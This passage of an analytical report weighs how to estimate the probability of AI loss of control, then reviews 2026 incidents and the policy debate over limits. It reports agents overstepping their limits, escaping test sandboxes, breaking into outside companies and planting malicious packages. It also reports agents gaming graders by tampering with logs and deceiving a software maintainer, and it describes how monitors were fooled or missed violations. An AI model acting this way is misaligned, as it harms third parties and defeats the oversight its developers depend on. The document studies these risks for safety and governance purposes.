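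Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by dividing it into stages. They don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by using enough stages.

He also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had assumed at each step that the earlier ones had gone well, and had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. A commenter thought Kaufman could still have underestimated the later steps. If cryonics companies kept people frozen for decades, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful,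 which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival.

The word "fallacy" goes too far, because multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes full account of the earlier steps. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did it all the time. Carlsmith made his estimates conditional and warned about all three problems himself. He called his total a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. He suggested adding a percentage point or two, which is small if there are many other ways a catastrophe could happen.

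*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the framing of Carlsmith's whole argument. Carlsmith asks what has to happen for catastrophe, whereas the reviewer would ask what has to happen for people to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. This choice can greatly change the estimated risk. If catastrophe needs six independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 0.7, its probability is 12%. If safety needs six independent things to go right, each with the same probability, the chance of failure is 88%. The review reports a similar concern from Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures could be enough.

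In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival but structure the argument differently. Humanity survives if any one of four layers holds. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If neither happens, the systems' own goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of failing, the risk of catastrophe, which requires all four to fail, would be about 6%, but they stress that the risk depends on whether the layers fail independently.

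Listing routes to catastrophe can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which many slightly exaggerated probabilities combine into a large one. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%, and few people can reliably tell 1% from 5% for an event that has never happened.

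Engineers represent both structures in a fault tree, which has the unwanted event at the top. Below it, "and" gates join causes that must all occur, and "or" gates join causes that are each enough on their own. Luuk places his chain of conditions alongside earlier disjunctive and fault-tree analyses by Barrett and Baum (2016) and Sotala (2018). A tree makes it easier to see whether someone has left out a route or treated an optional step as necessary, though it doesn't supply the probabilities.

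### How much correlation matters

Suppose that losing control requires six conditions, each with a probability of 0.7. If they are independent, then:

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

Now suppose that they share a common cause. There is an even chance that AI companies end up in a reckless race, in which case each condition has a probability of 0.95. Otherwise each has a probability of 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but the joint probability is three times as high:

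½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.37

Multiplying still works here if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The first condition has a probability of 0.70, and the next five have probabilities of 0.79, 0.86, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94. These rise because each condition that holds makes it more likely that the race is on. Using 0.7 for all six would be the first mistake Yudkowsky describes.

The difference grows as conditions are met. Once four of the six hold, the chance that the last two will also hold is 0.49 if they are independent and 0.87 in the race example. Trump's chances rose in a similar way. A low estimate made before any conditions held can therefore become outdated quickly.

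Several routes also raise the total. With three independent routes, each at 0.12, the chance that at least one leads to loss of control is:

1 − 0.88³ ≈ 0.32

Correlation makes it less likely that at least one of several alternative routes succeeds, which is the opposite of its effect on required conditions. If three routes are independent and each has a probability of 0.37, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.75. If the same race drives all three, that chance is only 0.50, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. Someone who argues both that the conditions share a cause and that there are many routes can't simply add the two effects.

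These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence of how likely loss of control is. They illustrate why we can infer little about that likelihood from the number of conditions alone. With the same six conditions and the same average probability, the probability that all six hold is 0.12 or 0.37, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured.

### What could make the conditions hold together?

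Rising general capability is the most obvious factor that could make ability, opportunity and dependence more likely at the same time. A model that gets better at planning will often also get better at deceiving people and recognising tests. It also becomes more useful, so companies give it more access and come to depend on it.

Competitive haste can also weaken testing, permission controls and repairs at several companies at once. Carlsmith expected the least responsible developers to accept the risk first and put pressure on others to follow. He also pointed out that if AI automates its own development, capability may rise so quickly that people have little time to learn from early failures. Automated research could therefore affect several of his premises, not just the first.

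Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures can become correlated when essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. If a hospital and a power company use the same model, a fault that gets past the hospital's checks may well get past the power company's.

Some causes work in the opposite direction. An early disaster could lead to recalls, new laws or an international agreement, making the later steps less likely. The probability of all the steps happening could then be lower than if they were independent. This depends partly on whether governments have enough time to respond before the next step.

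### Breaking a necessary link

Even if the probabilities are unknown, governance can close a route to loss of control by blocking any one of its necessary conditions. In the race example, a barrier that holds the probability of one condition at 0.1 would cut the overall probability from 0.37 to 0.04. A regulator could see that this was worthwhile without knowing whether the original figure was really 0.37.

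The barrier has to keep working when the other safeguards fail. If the race weakened it too, making the condition's probability 0.5 in a race and 0.1 otherwise, the total would be 0.19, nearly five times as high. A company's promise to delay a release is vulnerable in this way, because the pressure to break it is greatest when the delay is most needed. Using one copy of a model to monitor another is also vulnerable, since both may have the same fault. A physical key held by an outside organisation is less exposed to either problem.

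Closing one route leaves the others open, as Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise. If three independent routes each have a 0.12 probability of leading to loss of control, completely blocking one reduces the total probability only from 0.32 to 0.23. It is therefore better to target a link that several routes share, such as the quick step from knowledge to control that both of Luuk's fast routes depend on. Luuk recommends approvals at that step, but they would do much less against passive loss of control, where the people giving approval may have stopped questioning what the AI recommends.

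## Which of these conditions are present today?

AI agents have already broken into the systems of real companies, and they often break rules when a task is hard. Nobody has yet seen an agent hold out against people who knew about it and were trying to shut it down. The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026.

### A small rogue deployment

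METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR work with their most capable internal models, read those models' unedited reasoning, and see private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, which closely match Bengio and colleagues' three conditions.

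METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to remove. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. A company could therefore end a rogue deployment once it knew about it, but might not find out for some time if it suspected nothing.

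These findings cover February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR expected them to become outdated quickly. It thought agents would be able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The companies kept some influence over the result. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and each could remove private information about itself. METR would object to a removal only for fairly strong reasons. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies could not veto the report, so the overall finding is probably sound. Readers can't tell from it, though, whether one of the four was much worse than the rest.

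### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two months later, agents at OpenAI ran an operation of their own for about eleven days, which the company describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was testing research models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate with other agents. But the sandboxes got software from one shared service, and agents discovered they could use it to leave each other notes and reach the internet.

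Agents had first done this in May, during training. An internal team noticed some of it late that month, but the people who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not understand its cause. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the notes as a side effect, and restarted the tests. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board.

Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, which was easy to work out from public code, but some had read that the grader would check how they found it. These agents looked for solutions elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check how agents found the answer, so the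 hacking did not raise their scores.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the grader accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

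The agents behaved differently from one another. One held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems, noting in its written reasoning that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some sabotaged a transfer of private data.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI says its own alarm flagged unusual activity involving login credentials three days later, and staff connected the two events the next day. A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), reports that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it about the break-in. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed either way before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the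 FBI.

OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The outside review covers only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. That excludes the weeks of training in which the behaviour began and most of the final week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

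### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, which it found while gathering transcripts for METR. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

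One outside partner built all four hacking exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In each of four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the systems were real, but continued the attack. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

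Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to the public library that most Python programmers use. The library's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had installed it by then. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged at first, but when it reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most runs. In the fourth case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

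By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's public disclosure, these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of the institute's hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and the developers' filters off, to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

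In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public notes offering to work with others, and later agents found and used them. A faulty prompt had made some tasks look impossible, much like the unsolved tasks at OpenAI, but agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions.

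The activity began on July 25, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its security staff noticed the activity on July 28, when an alarm flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and they stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only alert people had prevented it.

Similar events have involved other developers' models. US congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department in August that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites a news report that a Meta model hacked another company during testing.

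The tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute all ran without the full safeguards of public products, so they are poor evidence of how often a public chatbot would do such things. They are better evidence about internal deployment, where companies use their strongest models first and, as OpenAI found, may not apply the same protections. All these events were deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale, because the known damage was far below $1.4 billion and people could stop the agents once they found out.

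### Ability

In the spring, METR found that agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which an agent would need to survive a company's attempt to remove it.

AI models have become better at breaking into networks since then. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute built a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and did not add any weaknesses on purpose. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. But a set-up error gave the model a head start. There was also no security team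 defending the network, so the test doesn't show whether the model could outlast one.

The Hugging Face incident offers a little evidence on that point. OpenAI's agents survived one clean-up, since they had a new message board on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the shared service. But the people who cleaned up didn't know there was a message board to remove. Once OpenAI set out to stop the agents, it succeeded. The agents also weren't stealthy. Their traffic had crashed the shared service, and they got in each other's way on Hugging Face's servers.

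Having many agents made up for some of these weaknesses. The agents divided the search for passwords and security flaws among themselves and picked up where others had left off, so the group could do far more than any one of them. Tests of a single agent may therefore understate what a large internal deployment can do. Huang and colleagues scored each model separately, so their scores may also understate it.

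Self-copying, one of the abilities on Bengio and colleagues' list, played no part in Anthropic's first three cases. Anthropic reported that Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape its test environment.

### Propensity

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken drastic steps to gain long-term power.

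The summer's incidents mostly fit that description. The main doubt comes from OpenAI's message board, where some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The wider effort was still aimed at beating a test, but an agent that gathers access for possible later use is already doing part of what researchers fear from a system with larger aims.

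Anthropic changed its mind about why its models had misbehaved. In July it mainly blamed the set-up, because the models' reasoning had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies the next step. It still found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task.

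Newer Claude models did better in simulated repeats. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one exercise, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a repeat of the software-package attack, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation. Because they were right, their behaviour in that test may not carry over to real systems.

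Newer models can behave worse than older ones. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The institute found a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AI models simulated the whole setting and the usual filters were off, so the figure doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra would do this on the live internet.

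The institute ran these simulations before GPT-6 Astra's public release. Testing models just before release can't cover every risk from internal use, because some models are never meant for release, including the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are hard to interpret, because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave worse elsewhere. ai-monitor reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85% of the institute's test runs as tests, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. Even a low true rate would matter at scale. If 1% of agents broke the rules, a company running 30,000 agents would have about 300 breaking them.

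Propensity also depends on a model's surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

### Opportunity

The institute's figures, relayed by ai-monitor, indicate how much work agents do inside the laboratories. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automatic monitor flags around 100,000 logs, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents finish nearly half of the multi-hour research tasks without help.

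These figures are also evidence of the passive form of loss of control. Nobody can carefully review six days of work in one day, so researchers have to take much of it on trust. But OpenAI could still stop work it badly wanted to continue. It paused training, which delayed its research at what it called "significant cost".

How much agents could do undetected depends on monitoring. In the spring, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned this in private notes, and would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had covered those notes, as they can cover a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for the models of the time to do the same.

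That reassurance holds only while models write out their reasoning on hard tasks. METR found that the most capable models of early 2026 needed to do this, but ai-monitor reports that newer ones increasingly solve complex tasks without visible steps. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it could see only another model's behaviour, and 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tried some new monitors on its own incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Other monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, caught the attack reliably.

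OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy check to pass, since the company had improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done. In July, OpenAI was already monitoring much of its training and internal coding, but it hadn't applied those monitors to the tests involving these agents.

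Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. The delays in 2026 support her argument. The institute took three days to notice its agents, OpenAI took eleven days from the new message board to the alarm, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case.

### How the official judgements changed

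In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause loss of control, and the Singapore Consensus took a similar view in July. The directors of the AI Security Institute were less reassuring on November 29 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that they saw "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

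Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In one passage, the directors warn that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that they remain highly uncertain. The Straits Times also attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer", but in the transcript those words are Burnham's own.

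The letter is consistent with the two earlier judgements, which concerned what AI systems could do at the time. The directors were asking whether people could still control much more capable systems. Today's systems can be too weak to escape control even if nobody has a reliable method for controlling their successors.

The facts had changed too. ai-monitor reports that AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February and 26% by the time of the letter. METR had found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI had rated a model "High" for self-improvement for the first time. OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in became public only on July 21, probably too late to affect the Singapore Consensus. At the start of the year, people could take comfort in models' limited abilities. After the break-ins, safety depended more on how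 models behave and how well people watch them, and the directors found the evidence on both lacking.

### The verdict on each condition

At OpenAI in July, agents were able to break into another company, were ready to do so to complete a task, and had an opportunity that nobody was monitoring. People still regained control because the agents could not withstand a deliberate effort to stop them. The most important unknown is whether December's models could withstand such an effort. METR's assessment dates from March, and the institute's newest test did not include defenders.

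| Condition | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to break into outside systems | Met | Agents did so at several real companies, though with safeguards reduced or off |
| Ability to outlast a determined shutdown | Unknown | METR judged it not met in early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since |
| Readiness to break rules to finish a task | Met | It appears in tests and real incidents, at rates that differ widely between models |
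| Readiness to seek lasting power | Not met on current evidence | METR and Anthropic found no real case, but models often recognise tests |
| Access to important systems | Met inside laboratories | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster |
| Monitoring weak enough to evade | Partly met | Monitors catch much misbehaviour, but have gaps in coverage and can be misled |
| Dependence that stops people from intervening | Partly met | People review little of what agents do, but OpenAI still halted major training runs |
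| A closed research loop | Not met | People still set the direction and decide what goes into the next model |

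## Should limits rest on harms already seen or on possible loss of control?

AI agents broke into several real companies in 2026, but nobody knows of an agent that survived a deliberate attempt to shut it down. People who accept both facts still disagree about where to set limits on AI development. Those who take the evidence-first view would restrict AI because of harms that have occurred or that solid evidence points to. Those who take the precautionary view would set limits in advance to prevent loss of control, whatever its estimated probability. Those who take the precursor view think some of today's failures have the same causes as a future loss of control would, so governments should already limit those causes.

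### The case for waiting for evidence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give a full defence of the evidence-first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). They think a technology can be both "normal" and important, and they compare AI with electricity. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly too, and people to stay in control of it without drastic policies.

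Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out. They put it in the same class as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and the 2% reflected only imprecise measurements, which later observations corrected. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because more observation probably wouldn't settle it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to make reducing the uncertainty about misalignment a goal in itself, by funding research and monitoring how AI fails in use.

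Their main reason for thinking the risk may be zero is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. But the agents at OpenAI in July were still being tested when they broke out, and they had been given their access without first earning trust.

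Kapoor and Narayanan also object to basing policy on probabilities. The usual method multiplies the harm an outcome would cause by its probability, then compares the result with the cost of preventing it. This works for car insurance, where there are records of past accidents, and for poker, where players can calculate the odds. AI catastrophe has no such records or calculable odds, so the estimates are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

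Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found such numbers throughout 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They think the numbers make speculation look objective and imply that somebody must act. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. That is a fair criticism of the literature they read, but they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover the measurements and incident reports of 2026.

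Another argument is that a liberal state has no legitimate basis for restricting people's freedom when its reasons are controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument, and in their experience it drove many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. But a company that builds a dangerous system also acts on a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough, and it exposes other people to the risk without their consent.

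Rules based on forecasts can also do harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or it bypasses the normal democratic process. They don't rule out such interventions, but they want stronger justification for those that show more of these signs.

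Their main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. With AI, the two expect governments to demand ever more power, because knowledge of how to build it is already widespread and each restriction would soon need another to support it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that government vetting of models could protect established companies from new competitors.

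Some critics also think that talk of extinction distracts from real problems. Bareis and colleagues point out that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention given to a distant future is taken away from present harms. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, also calls artificial general intelligence a distraction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Companies may well profit from sounding powerful, but the danger could still be real. Some warnings also come from people leaving these companies, such as Coxon, who gave his as he resigned from Anthropic.

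Kapoor and Narayanan still want governments to act, by investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders learned to use them on their own systems first. According to a legal review on Jotwell, the argument is also compatible with laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

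### The case for ruling out what nobody can undo

Societies usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, for example by recalling a car, withdrawing a drug or grounding an aircraft. This works only if someone can still withdraw the product, and after a strict loss of control nobody could.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They add that governments took decades to face climate change and may not have that long with AI. They give no probability for losing control of AI.

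Some proposals would put the burden of proof on developers. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't reliably show that the model lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. Developers of the most powerful models would therefore have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, based on claims that others could test and potentially disprove. The method comes from industries such as aviation and medical devices. It also suits people who disagree about how capable AI will become, since the case should be easier to make for a limited system.

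Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that governments should be ready to license the development of systems able to evade human control, and to halt it until protections are adequate. They want requirements that tighten automatically as AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows. Small, predictable models would face little scrutiny, so the limit is much narrower than a general ban, though it could be very strict for a few companies.

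In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle combined with the human right to life. As they word the principle, where there is potential for significant harm, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay may have irreversible consequences. The principle is best known from environmental law, but they argue that it has become a general principle of international law.

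They acknowledge that most experts who give this warning don't claim the probability is high, only that it is unclear and so can't be dismissed. The European Union's AI Act does not directly address extinction, but it requires that people can safely switch off high-risk systems. The first step of the legal argument is open to challenge because lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires. Even if courts accepted the argument, a duty to regulate would not determine how strict the rules must be.

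Governments also have a practical reason to start early. According to *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, they need years to build the expertise and institutions to oversee systems as transformative as the industrial revolution. A government that waits for such systems to appear won't have the staff to respond. This argument holds even if loss of control is unlikely, but it supports building the capacity to impose limits more than imposing them now.

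### A constraint and a weighed cost

A weighed cost can be outweighed if the benefit is large enough, whereas a constraint cannot. Suppose a laboratory wants to run a new group of highly capable research agents. The work is worth 100, in any unit, and losing control of the agents would cost 10,000. If the laboratory treats loss of control as a weighed cost, it calculates:

net value = benefit − *p* × 10,000

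Here *p* is the probability of losing control. With a benefit of 100, the laboratory should go ahead if *p* is below 1%. Suppose instead that the regulator sets a constraint that nobody may run the agents until an outside team has shown that it can shut them down while they resist.

| Rule | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed cost, benefit of 100 | +90: go ahead | 0: undecided | −900: stop |
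| Weighed cost, benefit of 1,000 | +990: go ahead | +900: go ahead | 0: undecided |
| Constraint, shutdown test failed | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Constraint, shutdown test passed | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |

People who disagree about the probability will reach different decisions from the weighed cost. Someone who believes 0.1% would run the agents, and someone who believes 10% would not. Averaging the two estimates equally doesn't settle the dispute fairly either, because *p* is then 5.05% and the net value is −405, which still favors the pessimist's choice. The size of the loss is equally disputable. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, repeat a common argument that preventing an enormous loss is worthwhile even if its probability is very low. Anyone who counts all future generations in the loss can use this argument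 to block nearly anything.

The constraint avoids this dispute because people who disagree about *p* can still watch the same shutdown test. It would lose that advantage if the regulator worded the limit as a probability, such as "no more than a 0.1% risk", because the two camps would disagree about whether the laboratory had met it. As the bottom row shows, the constraint also lets the laboratory take a terrible bet if the test misses the real danger and *p* is still 10% after the agents pass.

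A constraint also costs something when the optimist is right. Stopping the agents then wastes 90, while running them costs 900 on average if the pessimist is right. If *q* is the probability that the pessimist is right, stopping is better when:

900 × *q* > 90 × (1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above about 9%. So even someone who thinks the pessimist is probably wrong can have good reason to accept the constraint. The numbers are invented, and a smaller loss or a larger benefit would make the constraint harder to justify.

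### Does precaution forbid everything?

The standard objection to the precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized, is that it can forbid both action and inaction, because almost any choice, including doing nothing, carries some chance of disaster.

AI illustrates the objection well, because a cautious person could also argue for building powerful AI faster. If governments restrict the strongest models, defenders may lose tools for finding security flaws while determined attackers train their own. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies would leave many services dependent on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all. They add that only those companies' researchers would have the access that safety research needs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI as a mere tool, but also warns against slowing down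 defence while adversaries speed up their attacks.

This defeats any rule against every action that might conceivably end in catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues defend a weaker rule, under which uncertainty only fails to excuse delay. That rule can't therefore forbid both choices, but it also gives little guidance when each choice risks irreversible harm.

Some of these cases can be decided by whether a mistake could be reversed. If a year's pause in AI development delays a new medicine, people die who would have lived, and nothing can make up for that. But the society that paused can see its mistake and resume development, whereas it could not reverse a strict loss of control. The difference is smaller if the restriction is also hard to reverse. A government that decides who may build powerful AI could use that power to entrench itself, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count a permanent dystopia,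 like extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

The case for a limit therefore depends on what it forbids. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection are useful whether or not AI ever threatens human control. They contrast these with releasing powerful models openly, which is useful if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, and with restricting such models to a few organizations, which has the opposite effects. The precautionary objection is weak against a shutdown test, which causes a delay but protects people in either case. It is much stronger against a ban on open models, which might prevent one catastrophe and contribute to another.

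Shifting the burden of proof to developers remains a problem. If no test can rule out a dangerous ability, the developer of a very capable system may never be able to prove it safe, and the requirement would then be a ban in practice. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues seem prepared for this, since they say "extreme governance measures" would be necessary if safety remains too difficult. Their position is consistent, but people who think the risk may be zero have little reason to accept it.

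### Present failures as precursors

The precursor view is an attempt to avoid choosing between present and future harms. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues themselves say that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen develop a version of this view that doesn't assume anyone will ever build human-level AI. They use the idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example.

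Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several chains of causes through which AI's present effects might contribute to extreme risks. In one, governments come to believe that they are in an AI race, cooperate less, put less effort into safety and invest in autonomous weapons. Another involves the power of technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A company that can put this much pressure on a government may also be able to resist limits on its AI. But most of these chains lead to disasters such as nuclear war, not to AI escaping human control, and they do not show that today's failures predict loss of control.

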